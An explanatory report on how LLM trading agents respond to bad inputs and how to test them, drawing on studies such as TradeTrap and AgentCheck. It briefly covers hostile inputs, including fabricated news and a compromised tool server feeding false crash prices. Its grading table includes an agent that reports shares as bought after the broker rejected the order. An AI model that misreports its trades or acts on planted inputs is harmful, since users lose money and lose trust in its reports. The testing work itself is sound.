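# How LLM trading agents behave when their inputs are corrupted, incomplete or unfamiliar

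## How an LLM trading agent turns inputs into orders

An LLM trading agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads information about a market and an account and decides which orders to place. Conventional trading programs, which have existed for decades, calculate orders from numbers using a formula someone wrote in advance, and ignore anything the formula leaves out. An LLM agent also reads text, including news stories, social media posts and plain-English instructions from the person whose money it trades. This wider range of inputs is most of its appeal, but it also means that errors can come from many more sources. A language model can produce a fluent, sensible-looking decision from almost any text, even text that contains a wrong number.

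Trading mistakes are hard to undo. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents, describes actions in financial markets as "financially irreversible". Once an order fills, meaning that someone has taken the other side of the trade, the agent can only trade again at the new price.

### One decision, from feed to broker

A user might give a trading agent a standing instruction to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls 2% or more in a day. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a support page from the American retail broker, includes a very similar sample request. The language model acts on such an instruction only when ordinary software, known as the harness, calls it. The harness builds the model's prompt, runs its tools, checks its output and sends its orders.

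The harness combines recent prices, any available news, the user's instructions and the account state (the agent's record of its cash, holdings, open orders and past trades) into one long text, the prompt. The model has no other information about the current market, so if the prompt gives the price as $49, the model bases its decision on $49 even if the actual price is different.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write the whole step as a function:

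π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is the day's market snapshot (opening, high, low and closing prices, trading volume, and indicators computed from them), and x is text covering news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analyst commentary. From these, the agent π produces an action α (BUY, SELL or HOLD), a whole number of shares q, and two exit prices. The take-profit price tp is where it sells to collect a gain. The stop-loss price sl triggers an automatic sale if the price falls that far, to limit a loss. The paper's own test agent is minimal, with 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

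Larger agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to outside software, such as "get price" or "place order". Many of these calls now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for calling tools that others publish. Robinhood publishes such tools, and an agent that connects to them can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place trades only in one account that the customer opens for it.

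The model returns text, which the harness has to turn into an order. At this point the harness can check that the reply has the right format, that the ticker exists, and that the order would not push a holding past a cap. A cap set in ordinary code is a hard limit, because nothing the model writes can change it. Wang and Saxena audited the seven designs in their review that come with code and found no stop-loss or position limit outside the model in any of them. This is partly because they are research code, and none of the seven has a path for sending orders to a broker. But builders copy these designs, the most widely used of which has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and anyone who connects one to real money has to add the limits.

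The broker runs its own checks, mainly on whether the account can pay for the order, and then sends the order to the market. When the broker reports a fill, the harness updates its record of the account and uses that record in the next prompt. An error in the record therefore carries into every later decision until something corrects it.

### Adaptive and procedural agents

Agents differ in how much of this sequence the model controls. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a study of trading agents under attack, divides the systems in practical use into adaptive and procedural ones.

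In an adaptive agent, the model decides as it goes whether to use its tools to look up a price, search the news, check its holdings or trade. A single system prompt (the standing text that opens every session) sets out the model's role, its objectives and how to use the tools. The open-source project AI-Trader works this way. Claude Code and ChatGPT in effect do the same when a customer connects them to a broker's tools.

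A procedural agent moves through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution, in that order. Yan and colleagues name NoFX and ValueCell as examples. One prompt produces a trading signal for each asset, and another uses all the signals to decide the portfolio. Many academic designs give each stage to a separate model role, with analysts, researchers, a manager and a trader passing text along.

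An adaptive agent that receives an odd price can check it against another source or search the news for a reason, but it can also skip the check because nothing requires one. A procedural agent fetches the same fields every time, which makes it easier to predict and test, but its later stages tend to rely on whatever the earlier ones output. When Yan and colleagues fed false inputs to both designs, neither was consistently more robust.

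### Backtests, paper trading and live trading

There are three settings in which to watch an agent trade, and they catch different faults.

A backtest replays historical prices and lets the agent trade as if each day were the present. Backtests cost little, and a researcher can run the same month twice, once with clean inputs and once with a single input changed. Yan and colleagues backtested agents on about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index from October 1 to October 31, giving each agent $5,000 in starting cash. Their simulation left out fees and slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets. As a result, when one of their attacks raised an agent's trades over the month from 47 to 391, the extra trading cost the agent nothing. Backtests can also mislead because the model's training data may include what happened during the test period.

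In paper trading, the agent receives live data but sends its orders to a simulator. The future is unknown, and the data feeds can freeze or drop out, but the fills are simulated and the agent's orders never move the price. Only live trading, with real money at a real broker, combines live data with real fills and the agent's own effect on prices. However, nobody can rerun a live trading day without a fault to measure the fault's effect, so most of the controlled evidence on bad inputs comes from simulation.

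### Four kinds of bad input

A corrupted input contains a wrong value, such as a misplaced decimal point, a mistyped ticker, or a ledger entry for a trade that never took place. An incomplete input lacks something the decision needs, as when the volume field is blank, the news search returns nothing, or the latest price is an hour old. An unfamiliar input can cause trouble even when it is accurate and complete. It might concern a newly listed company, a kind of event the strategy never allowed for, or a change in the exchange's rules. A hostile input is one that somebody made to change what the agent does, such as a fabricated headline or an instruction hidden in a web page.

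These categories overlap. A hostile price is also a corrupted one, and it may look the same as a price entered by mistake. An agent also cannot safely treat every strange value as an error. Suppose a stock that closed at $50.00 opens at $5.00. The feed may have misplaced a decimal point, or the company may have split its stock ten for one, in which case $5.00 is correct and every holder now has ten times as many shares. The agent cannot tell which from the price alone, so it needs a second source. Wang and Saxena reach a similar conclusion about news. A fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest can match a true one word for word, so a filter that checks only the content cannot tell them apart.

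The hardest cases to catch are silent faults, where wrong, stale or missing data arrives looking normal and no error message comes with it.

### A price ten times too low

An agent manages $20,000, the same amount Wang and Saxena gave theirs. Its instructions let it put 25% of the account, or $5,000, into one stock. The stock trades at $50.00, so the right order is for 100 shares. But the feed shows $5.00, so the agent divides $5,000 by $5.00 and orders 1,000 shares. At the true price, they cost $50,000, which is 2.5 times the account balance.

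The agent has done its arithmetic correctly and followed its instructions. What happens next depends mostly on the order type and on checks outside the model. A limit order at $5.00, which sets the most the buyer will pay, would go unfilled because other buyers will pay $50. A market order accepts the going price, but the broker's check on funds would probably stop this one, since even a customer who can borrow as much again as the account holds has only $40,000 to spend. A price-band check, which is ordinary code in the harness that rejects prices too far from the last one, would stop the order earlier.

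Smaller errors are harder to catch. If the feed had shown $20.00, the agent would have ordered 250 shares, which would actually have cost $12,500. The account could have covered that, so the broker would have had no reason to reject the order, and the customer who asked for a 25% position would have ended up with one of 62.5%.

Stating the order in dollars removes the error in size, since the broker converts $5,000 into shares at its own price and buys 100. It does not correct a mistaken decision to buy, because an instruction to buy after a 2% fall will still trigger on a false 90% fall. Yan and colleagues observed something similar when they sent an adaptive agent false prices through a compromised MCP server. The prices showed Microsoft down 61% and Apple down 60%, and the agent treated the apparent crash as a discount and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks.

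### Failing safely

An agent fails safely when its response to a bad input keeps the possible loss within set bounds and makes the fault visible. With the $5.00 price, the agent could do this by placing no order and telling the user that the feed doesn't match yesterday's close.

When an agent doubts its inputs, doing nothing is often the right response. If the account holds only cash, an agent that doesn't trade misses at most a gain it might have made. But an account with open positions can lose money while the agent does nothing. Suppose the agent holds 100 shares bought at $50, with instructions to sell if the price falls to $45. The price feed freezes at $49 while the true price falls to $30. An agent that trusts the feed keeps the shares, and so does one that notices the freeze and stops trading as a precaution. Either way, the loss is $2,000 instead of the planned loss of about $500.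 With a short position, a bet on a fall using borrowed shares, there is no limit to the possible loss.

Selling everything at the first sign of trouble is no better as a general rule, because each glitch then causes a real sale. A stop-loss order already placed with the broker works better because it stays active when the agent has no data or is switched off, although it will fill at a lower price if the stock jumps straight past $45. The safe action therefore depends on what the account holds, and the agent's record of its holdings is one of the inputs that can be wrong. In the false-price test, the agent sold all its shares after the fake feed showed a rebound. The next day, it reasoned as though it still held nine shares of Apple and made no trade. In an order log, this error looks the same as a cautious decision not to trade, so the system has to make faults visible as well as limit the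 money they lose.

The bounds are commonly expressed in terms of drawdown and concentration. Drawdown is the percentage fall in portfolio value from a peak to the following low. Concentration is the share of the portfolio in a single asset. Higher concentration can lead to a larger drawdown. If the stock in the example falls 20%, the intended 25% position reduces the account's value by 5%, while the accidental 62.5% position reduces it by 12.5%. As an example of ordinary values, the adaptive agent of Yan and colleagues had a maximum drawdown of 2.33% in its clean run, which covered a single month in a rising market. Its largest holding averaged 26% of the portfolio and peaked at 39%.

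### Retail deployment in 2026

Agents of this kind reached ordinary investors in 2026. On May 27, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own agents to its platform through MCP. The agent can use only the money deposited in a dedicated account. Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information. By September 29 there were over 150,000, and Robinhood (2026) reported that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes these uses as transactions, but they include price lookups, and about 200 a day per account makes more sense as lookups than as trades.

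The September announcement also introduced Robinhood Agents, an in-app version that needs no technical skill. In the demonstration Roberts saw, users could choose between OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, all far newer than the GPT-4o-mini in Wang and Saxena's test agent. Roberts wrote that all of the roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but in Robinhood's own post, the company promised it "soon" to eligible US customers. Agentic accounts still hold a small share of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform. On the October earnings call, which 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) carries in Chinese, the company put the assets in these accounts at more than $250 million.

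Human approval of each trade is becoming optional. Robinhood's in-app agents ask for approval by default, but customers can turn this off. When Interactive Brokers connected ChatGPT and Grok alongside Claude in June, clients had to review and confirm every order in a separate tab (company release in 蕃新聞, *Interactive Brokers擴大人工智慧整合能力*, 2026). By October 22, the firm was letting connected AI platforms submit orders without approval for each trade (Bulusu, *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, 2026). eToro, Public and Coinbase also accept customers' agents through MCP. Charles Schwab has moved more slowly, with a limited pilot that began with one AI model and bars it from moving client funds (EconoTimes, *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*, 2026).

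Roberts found it unclear who would be legally liable if an agent's trades went wrong. In its terms, Robinhood puts the risk on the customer, warns that agents can "act on incomplete or outdated information" and disclaims responsibility for the resulting losses.

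## How a test is built and what counts as the right response

To find out how a bad input affects a trading agent, a tester runs the same scenario twice. The clean run uses correct inputs, and the second run changes only one of them, a controlled change called a perturbation. If the agent's decision differs, the cause is either the perturbation or the random variation that language models show even between identical runs. The tester can measure that variation by repeating the clean run. Most of the published methods come from work on general tool-using agents, such as those that book flights or handle customer complaints, but they also work for trading with a few changes.

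### The paired run

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, meaning a date, a market snapshot, an account and an instruction.
2. Run the agent on clean inputs, and record its decision and every reply its tools gave.
3. Choose one perturbation and write down the right response to it.
4. Run the scenario again, delivering the perturbation at a chosen point.
5. Record the new decision.
6. Compare the two decisions and classify the outcome.

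The tester should settle the right response before the second run, because a language model can give a plausible reason for almost any trade.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) built software that tests how an agent responds to an altered tool reply. It works with any agent that reaches its tools through MCP. During a first, clean run, it stores each tool reply under the tool's name, the arguments and the call's position. In the second run, it returns the stored replies, except for the one the tester has chosen to alter. An optional third run repeats the fault with a proposed fix in place, to see whether the failure goes away. When they reran 36 of their 120 scenarios on the same stored replies, every pass or fail result was the same.

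If the altered reply leads the agent to make a call that the clean run never made, AgentCheck sends that call to the real tool. This can spoil the comparison for a trading agent, because the price may have changed in the few minutes since the clean run. The tester therefore needs market data frozen at the moment of the decision. The clean run also calls the real tools, so "place order" has to be connected to a simulator.

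Pairing also gets weaker over a long backtest. Yan and colleagues started their clean and attacked agents from identical conditions, but once a single trade differs, the agents make every later decision with different accounts. The final balances show the accumulated effect of the attack. To isolate the effect on one decision, the tester has to reset the account before each pair.

### The flip rate

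The simplest summary of many paired runs is the flip rate, the share of scenarios in which the decision changed:

F = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ ≠ dᵢ′]

N is the number of scenarios, dᵢ is the decision in scenario i before the perturbation, and dᵢ′ is the decision after it. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match. If 30 of 200 decisions change, the flip rate is 15%.

The result depends on what counts as a different decision. The agent still buys the stock whose feed showed $20 instead of its true price of $50, but the order grows from 100 shares to 250. A flip rate based only on BUY, SELL or HOLD records no change. A trading test should therefore compare the ticker, the direction and the order type, and allow only a small tolerance on the number of shares.

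A test of a trading agent should compare the orders it places, not the explanations it gives. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that book travel and schedule meetings. It counts two runs as equivalent if they leave the system in the same final state, such as a confirmed seat for the right passenger, regardless of the steps the agent took or how it worded its reply.

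### Three cases of correct response

An agent's flipped decision can be a failure or the correct response, depending on what the perturbation did to the information.

Some perturbations leave the meaning of an input unchanged. If a user types "by 100 shares" instead of "buy 100 shares", or a news feed changes its date format, the agent's decision should stay the same. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. As *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it specifies how the outputs of several runs should relate to each other, without specifying the correct output. That suits trading well, because a tester can tell that a typo shouldn't change a decision to buy even when nobody yet knows whether buying is right.

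Other perturbations remove information the agent needs to make its decision. If the price is missing and the instruction is to buy after a 2% fall, the agent can't know whether to buy. It should look for the price elsewhere. If that fails, it should either reduce its risk or abstain, which means declining to act and saying why. Whether looking elsewhere can work depends on the fault. Gupta's list marks each fault as recoverable or not. For example, a timeout usually clears when the agent tries again, but an account suspension doesn't.

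Finally, the altered input may describe a real change, as when the tester replaces an ordinary earnings report with a profit warning. An agent that based its decision on the earnings should then decide differently, and it fails the test if it doesn't.

### How a test can reward an agent that ignores its inputs

An agent that buys regardless of what it reads would never change its decision across 100 scenarios with typos, so its flip rate would be zero and it would look perfectly robust. But it would fail all of another 100 scenarios in which a true profit warning should have stopped the purchase.

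A trading agent can make nearly the same decision whatever its inputs. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave trading agents 409 cases in which a large US stock had fallen 3% or more on bad news. One agent, based on a Gemini model, called almost every fall an overreaction and bought 96% of the time. It may have read each story carefully, but its picks did no better than buying every stock on the list. An agent that bought at random 96% of the time, without reading any inputs, would make different decisions in only about 8% of paired runs (2 × 0.96 × 0.04). So if an agent like this rarely changes its decisions when typos are added, that is very weak evidence that it handles typos well.

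In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether trading agents change their predictions when their inputs change. They used five published agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 30 dates for each of ten large US stocks. They altered or removed events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and changed technical and fundamental indicators. Only 18% to 31% of the predictions changed.

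Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were reciting memorized history. The dates ran from January 2022 to June 2023, before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model may well have known how each stock later performed. But the figures alone don't prove it. Some of the changes may not have justified a different prediction, and removing an event leaves the agent with less information, so the right response isn't simply the opposite trade. A sharper test would state in advance, for each scenario, which way the decision should move.

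Wang's study has more direct evidence of memory. Given only a ticker and dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of 59.2% of earnings reactions that occurred before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those that occurred after it. Wang also ran every decision twice, once with the company's name and once with it hidden. Both checks are useful in a test of bad inputs because an agent that remembers the outcome may react less to what it reads.

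Tests can also reward doing nothing. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Sometimes the right state is the original one, as when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. The problem is much smaller on the retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 out of 115.

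When the right answer in a trading test is to place no order, an agent that is switched off would pass. To guard against this, the tester can give credit for abstaining only when the agent states a reason, and can run dummy agents alongside the real ones. Wang included one rule that bought every falling stock and another that never bought. If either scores well on a test of bad inputs, the mix of scenarios is wrong.

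### Noise that leaves the task solvable

Before blaming an agent for a failure, the tester has to know that success was possible. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, made this a formal rule. They used a language model G to add noise to the inputs of general tool-using agents, and searched for the instructions θ that would make G's noise as harmful as possible:

θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1

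Here x is the clean input, and L is the loss of performance that the noise causes in a strong reference agent A, such as OpenAI's o3. S equals 1 only if the task still has a solution. Once found, θ* was fixed and used for all the agents, so that every model faced noise of the same kind and difficulty.

There were two kinds of noise, both modelled on logs of real conversations. User noise includes ambiguous or contradictory requests, irrelevant details and changes of subject. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete replies, wrong facts and misleading remarks. Across 24 models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% relative to the clean runs, and tool noise did more harm than user noise. Tool noise cut GPT-5.2's success rate on a set of customer-service tasks from 81% to 61%. Because the search favoured harmful noise, these figures are closer to stress-test results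 than to a forecast of everyday losses.

In one example, a passenger asks how many suitcases a booking allows. The clean reply from the airline's system gives the answer, one. The incomplete version omits the cabin class but keeps the number of suitcases, so the agent can still answer. The version with wrong facts gives the number as three, which is harder to reconcile with the rule because the agent can find the true number only if another call or record contradicts it.

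For trading, the rule is valuable but not enough on its own. A live price feed sometimes fails with no alternative source, and a test with only solvable tasks never checks whether the agent can stop. The tester should include unsolvable scenarios, label them, and score abstention as correct so that a cautious agent isn't penalized for it. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) checked for this problem after removing evidence from tool replies. At the heaviest setting, a human reader could recover at least part of the answer from the damaged reply in only 7 of 20 cases, but the scoring still required the original answer.

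### Grading the outcome

Four grades cover most of what a trading agent does with a bad input:

- Recovered: the agent found or worked out the right information and made the right decision.
- Abstained with a reason: it placed no order and said what was wrong.
- Acted within reduced limits: it flagged the problem and traded anyway, but with a smaller order or a cap on the price.
- Silently acted wrongly: it used the bad input as if nothing were the matter.

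AgentCheck uses similar labels: recovered, safe abort, propagated (the agent treated faulty data as correct) and crashed. Trading needs the grade for reduced limits because an agent can cut an order to a tenth of its size, whereas a meeting is either booked or not. Crashes are best counted separately because they place no bad order but leave any open positions unattended.

Ordinary code can check the order an agent places, but checking the agent's reason requires reading it. Mazumder and Lia used fixed rules to decide whether a run passed, and used a language model only to label how the agent had responded. The model's labels agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The model's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.69 and 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

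An agent can also place a correct order by luck. For example, an agent that believes a false price still buys the right number of shares if it states its order in dollars. AgentNoiseBench deals with this by giving credit only when the final result is right and every step was valid. This is stricter than Gupta's comparison of final states, and it costs more to run. A reasonable compromise for trading is to score the order first, then read the steps to see whether the agent recovered from the bad input or was lucky.

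### One snapshot, three faults

Norwell Pumps (ticker NWLP) is an invented company whose last price is $50.00, down 2.2% from its previous close of $51.10. The account holds $20,000 in cash, and the agent's instruction is to put 25% of it into the stock after a daily fall of 2% or more, using a limit order at the last price. In the clean run, the agent orders 100 shares at $50.00.

The tester now makes three changes, each in its own version of the test. In the first, the ticker becomes NWPL, but the company name is still correct. In the second, the last price is blank. In the third, the list of accepted order types, which used to include limit orders, shows only "AUC" because the exchange has moved the stock to a single daily auction.

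| Fault | Recovered | Abstained with a reason | Acted within reduced limits | Silently acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled ticker | Looks up the company and orders 100 shares of NWLP | Places no order and reports that the ticker and name don't match | Orders 50 shares of NWLP and flags the mismatch | Orders 100 shares of NWPL, whatever that is |
| Missing price | Fetches the price again, gets $50.00 and orders 100 shares | Places no order and reports the missing price | Reports the gap and orders 50 shares at no more than $50.07, a price that requires a 2% fall | Uses the previous close as today's price, finds no fall and holds without comment |
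| Unknown order type | Looks up the code and enters the auction for 100 shares at no more than $50.00 | Places no order and reports that it doesn't recognize the code | Looks up the code and enters the auction for 10 shares, noting that the rules are new to it | Sends an ordinary limit order, which the broker rejects, and reports the shares as bought |

The best available grade differs from row to row. Abstaining over the ticker is safe, but an agent that stops at every typo is of little use. Abstaining over the price may be the best an agent can do if no other source works. The tester should also check whether NWPL is another listed company's ticker. If it is, the typo creates a real conflict between two stocks, and the agent should ask the user.

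In this test, replacing an odd string of letters with the nearest familiar one corrects the ticker but makes the order type wrong. An agent that sent its original order in all three runs would have a flip rate of zero, but it would be wrong about the order type.

### Severity

Testers repeat a run with perturbations of several strengths to learn how much an agent can tolerate, since one perturbation of each kind shows only whether it can fail. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) added 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% noise to price and volume data to see whether warning signs that appeared in the agents' plans before a drawdown would still show up.

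Gupta used two scales, one for the wording of the task and one for the tools. The lightest rewording uses synonyms and new date formats, and the next level adds irrelevant details and corrections halfway through. The tool scale sets the chance that any one call fails. At a setting of 0.2, roughly 15% to 20% of calls fail. At the stronger of the two rewording levels tested, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, fell from 96.9% to 88.1%.

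A small error can be more dangerous than a large one. In the earlier example, the broker would probably have stopped the order based on a $5 price, but not the one based on $20. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that an explicit, severe tool failure could be easier for a model to recognize than an ambiguous mixture of old and partial data. Price tests should therefore include small errors as well as absurd ones.

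### Where and when the fault enters

Yan and colleagues divide a trading agent into four parts where a tester can inject a fault: market intelligence (incoming prices and news), strategy formulation (where the model turns them into a plan), the portfolio and its ledger, and trade execution. The same wrong number can have different effects in different parts. A false price of $5 in the market feed may trigger a purchase, whereas in the ledger it makes an existing holding look nearly worthless.

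A tester needs a record of every stage to find where a run went wrong. Xue's test system, TradeArena, stores the observations, signals, decisions, risk reports, orders and fills for each step, so the tester can replay the run and find the first difference.

The timing of a fault also affects how much harm it does. In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues injected noise early, in the middle or late in a task, and most models performed worst when it came in the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but in between tends to accept new information as reliable. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) always made the first tool call fail, so that every model met the fault at the same step. This makes models easier to compare but leaves out the middle of the task, where AgentNoiseBench found the most harm.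 A trading test can keep models comparable and still cover later stages by fixing the fault's position within each batch of runs and changing it between batches.

### One fault or several

Testing one fault at a time makes it possible to identify the cause of a failure. AgentCheck tests only single faults, and AgentNoiseBench leaves combined noise to future work. But faults in trading often occur together. One outage can freeze the price feed and make the news search return nothing, which removes a tool the agent might have used to check the price.

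Testing faults one at a time doesn't predict their combined effect well. When Zheng and colleagues paired faults of medium strength, the average success rate was 45%, compared with 62% for the harder fault of each pair alone. It makes sense to test each fault alone first, then combine faults that share a likely cause.

### Faults from real bug reports

To avoid testing faults that would never happen in practice, Zhou and colleagues tied each of their 22 types of perturbation to a published study or a GitHub bug report, and went back to every report they cited to check that it matched. In one, a user's typo ended up in the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed. In another, two MCP servers offered tools with the same name, which froze the software that connected to them. In a third, a popular agent framework set no default time limit on requests, so an agent could wait forever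 for a reply.

Some of the links are looser. One type combines a misleading claim about a tool's speed with an abbreviated name, but the cited report concerns servers that can swap tools mid-session, and Zhou and colleagues say they constructed the case themselves. A bug report also shows only that a fault has happened, not how often. AgentCheck, too, relies partly on cases of its own. It adapted 56 of its 120 scenarios from earlier benchmarks but wrote all of those on stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty data itself, and it advises readers to treat the findings on these as a hypothesis.

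None of these collections was made for trading. A firm that runs its own agent can draw better scenarios from its logs of rejected orders, gaps in price feeds and stock splits recorded a day late. It can turn each incident into a scenario with a known right response, then replay all of them after every change to the model or the harness to check whether an old fault has come back.

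## Typos, rewording, layout and units

A trading agent should make the same decision when a word is misspelled, a request is rephrased or a price list is reversed, because none of these changes the market. Language models handle misspelled words well but are less reliable when a prompt's layout changes or a number can be read two ways. The evidence on spelling comes from general tool-using agents, while the evidence on layout comes from trading agents, including two live deployments with real money.

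### Typos and paraphrases

Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench from 199 short tasks that an agent solves by making the right tool call. In one, the agent has to find the capital of Brazil and has three similar tools to choose from. They used 22 types of perturbation to produce 3,522 altered versions of the tasks, then ran 21 models on them. Twenty were open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, including two the team had trained on noisy inputs. The other was OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025. All are smaller or older than the models Robinhood offered its customers in September 2026.

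On the unaltered tasks, the models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 78%. The perturbations then lowered it by very different amounts:

| What changed | Examples | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typos in the request, or paraphrases of the request or of a tool's description | Under 5 points for every model |
| Choice of tools | A second tool with the same name, or a similar tool that does the wrong job | 10 to 20 points |
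| Claims about cost or speed | A rival tool whose name suggests that it is cheap or fast | About 40 points |
| Errors while running | A timeout or an expired login on the first call | About 30 points |

With so few tasks, each model's margin of error is about seven points, so no single model's loss from rewording is distinguishable from zero. But all 21 models lost between 0.9 and 4.9 points, so rewording probably lowers scores slightly, although the results aren't independent because all the models faced the same altered tasks. o4-mini lost 4.9 points, so it was no more robust than the small open models.

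The typos were also fairly mild. One request is for the type of gene mutation linked to the code rs6034464. The altered version misspells "the", "mutation" and "Polymorphism" but leaves the code intact, which is the part the tool needs. Zhou and colleagues had to use an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the typos, because stronger ones tended to correct them silently or refuse to add them. Silent correction helps with ordinary words but is riskier with tickers, because an odd-looking ticker may be correct.

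Claims about cost or speed caused a much larger loss. They are also changes in wording, but in text that the customer never sees. In these tests, the request might ask for a cost-effective option, and a rival tool had a name ending in a word such as "Budget" or "Fast". Models most often failed by choosing the tool whose name suggested efficiency, even when its description listed a higher cost. Larger models didn't reliably do better. In one family, the 32-billion-parameter version lost 51 points and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 43.

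A trading agent would face a similar choice between a tool called "get_quote" and one called "get_quote_fast" whose description says that its prices are 15 minutes old. An agent that chose the second tool because of its name would trade on stale prices. Descriptions can also be wrong. In one bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite, a misleading description of a filter led to a tool returning every record instead of the ones requested, with no error message. If that happened with a broker's order list, an agent asked to cancel its orders in one stock might cancel its orders in every stock.

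### One wrong character in a ticker

Readers can correct a typo in an ordinary word when the misspelling can only mean one thing, as with "mutaiton" for "mutation". Typos in tickers are much harder to correct because many similar strings are also valid tickers.

There are 17,576 possible three-letter tickers (26³). Suppose that 2,000 of them are in use, spread evenly. Changing one letter of a ticker can produce 75 others, since each of the three letters can be replaced by any of 25. On average, about 8.5 of these would be real securities (75 × 2,000 / 17,576).

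The harm from a typo depends on what the agent does with it. If the agent copies a mistyped ticker into an order and no such ticker exists, the broker rejects the order and the fault is visible, as it was with the misspelled tool name that crashed a program. If the mistyped ticker belongs to another company, the agent buys the wrong shares, and the order passes all the broker's checks.

An agent that corrects spelling can also change a ticker that was already correct. A customer may want shares in a small company whose ticker is one letter away from a famous company's. If the agent changes the ticker, it buys shares in the famous company instead, and its explanation will probably describe that company accurately.

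If the request also contains the company's name, the harness can catch both mistakes by looking up the ticker and comparing the name it finds with the one the customer gave. If the names differ, it can ask the customer to clarify. It should also reject characters that don't belong in a ticker, because an attacker can insert letters from another alphabet that look identical to the correct ones on a screen.

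Rewording a request can misdirect an agent in a similar way. In another of the bug reports, an agent sent a request to summarize a document to a search tool instead of the tool for listing the document's contents, and the developers fixed this by rewriting the tools' descriptions. A tester can use a paired run to check that "Get me out of Norwell" and "sell all my Norwell shares" lead to the same order, as they should.

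### Prices in reverse order

Trial runs for Alpha Arena, a live trading contest between language models, exposed a problem with layout. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* (2025) describes the tr/runs and the contest itself. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures on the exchange Hyperliquid until November 3, 2025. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Every two to three minutes, each model received a page of prices, indicators and account figures, with no news, and replied with a trade or a decision to hold.

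Early versions of the prompt listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the lists as oldest to newest, even though the prompt stated the order. Nof1 fixed the error by reversing the lists.

The corrected prompt, for example, lists ten bitcoin prices at three-minute intervals, starting at $107,726.50 and ending at $107,982.50, a rise of 0.24%. If a model read the list backwards, the prices would appear to fall by about the same amount. Every number would still be correct, so a check for missing or implausible values would not catch the error. The indicators would probably not reveal it either, because the prompt lists them in the same order as the prices and the model would read them backwards too.

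One clue would remain, because the prompt also states the current price separately, and it matches the newest price in the list. A model that compared the two could work out which end of the list was the most recent. A date beside each price would make the order clearer, but the sample prompt has no dates and uses headings instead.

Nof1 doesn't say which models made the mistake or how often, so its error rate can't be compared with the one for typos. Nof1 suggests that current models expect data in a certain format, which would be unsurprising, since most price tables and charts run forward in time. But account histories and news feeds often put the newest item first, so an adaptive agent that fetches its own data will encounter both orders in one session. The harness can sort every series the same way before the model reads it.

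In the trial runs, the prompt also used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. Sometimes the models correctly assumed that the terms meant the same thing, and sometimes they became indecisive. Clear definitions solved this. Nof1 argues that a reliable agent should settle on a clear assumption and proceed. This advice is risky for an account that borrows money, because brokers can use the two terms for different amounts. If a broker counts unrealized gains as collateral but not as cash, for example, an agent that assumes the amounts are equal may place an order that is too large. A harness that uses one term throughout and defines it is safer.

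### Where a sentence stands in the prompt

The most detailed evidence on layout comes from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day market in which customers could set up trading agents but could not choose individual trades. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents trading 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose appeal rests largely on a joke or a theme. Customers funded the agents with real ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The agents made about 300,000 transactions worth roughly $20 million.

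Every agent ran on the same open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The harness prompted each agent about 12 to 15 times an hour, and each time the agent had to buy, sell or observe (do nothing). Customers steered their agents with written strategies and five sliders, set from 1 to 5, for things like trading activity and trade size. The harness turned these settings into text in the prompt.

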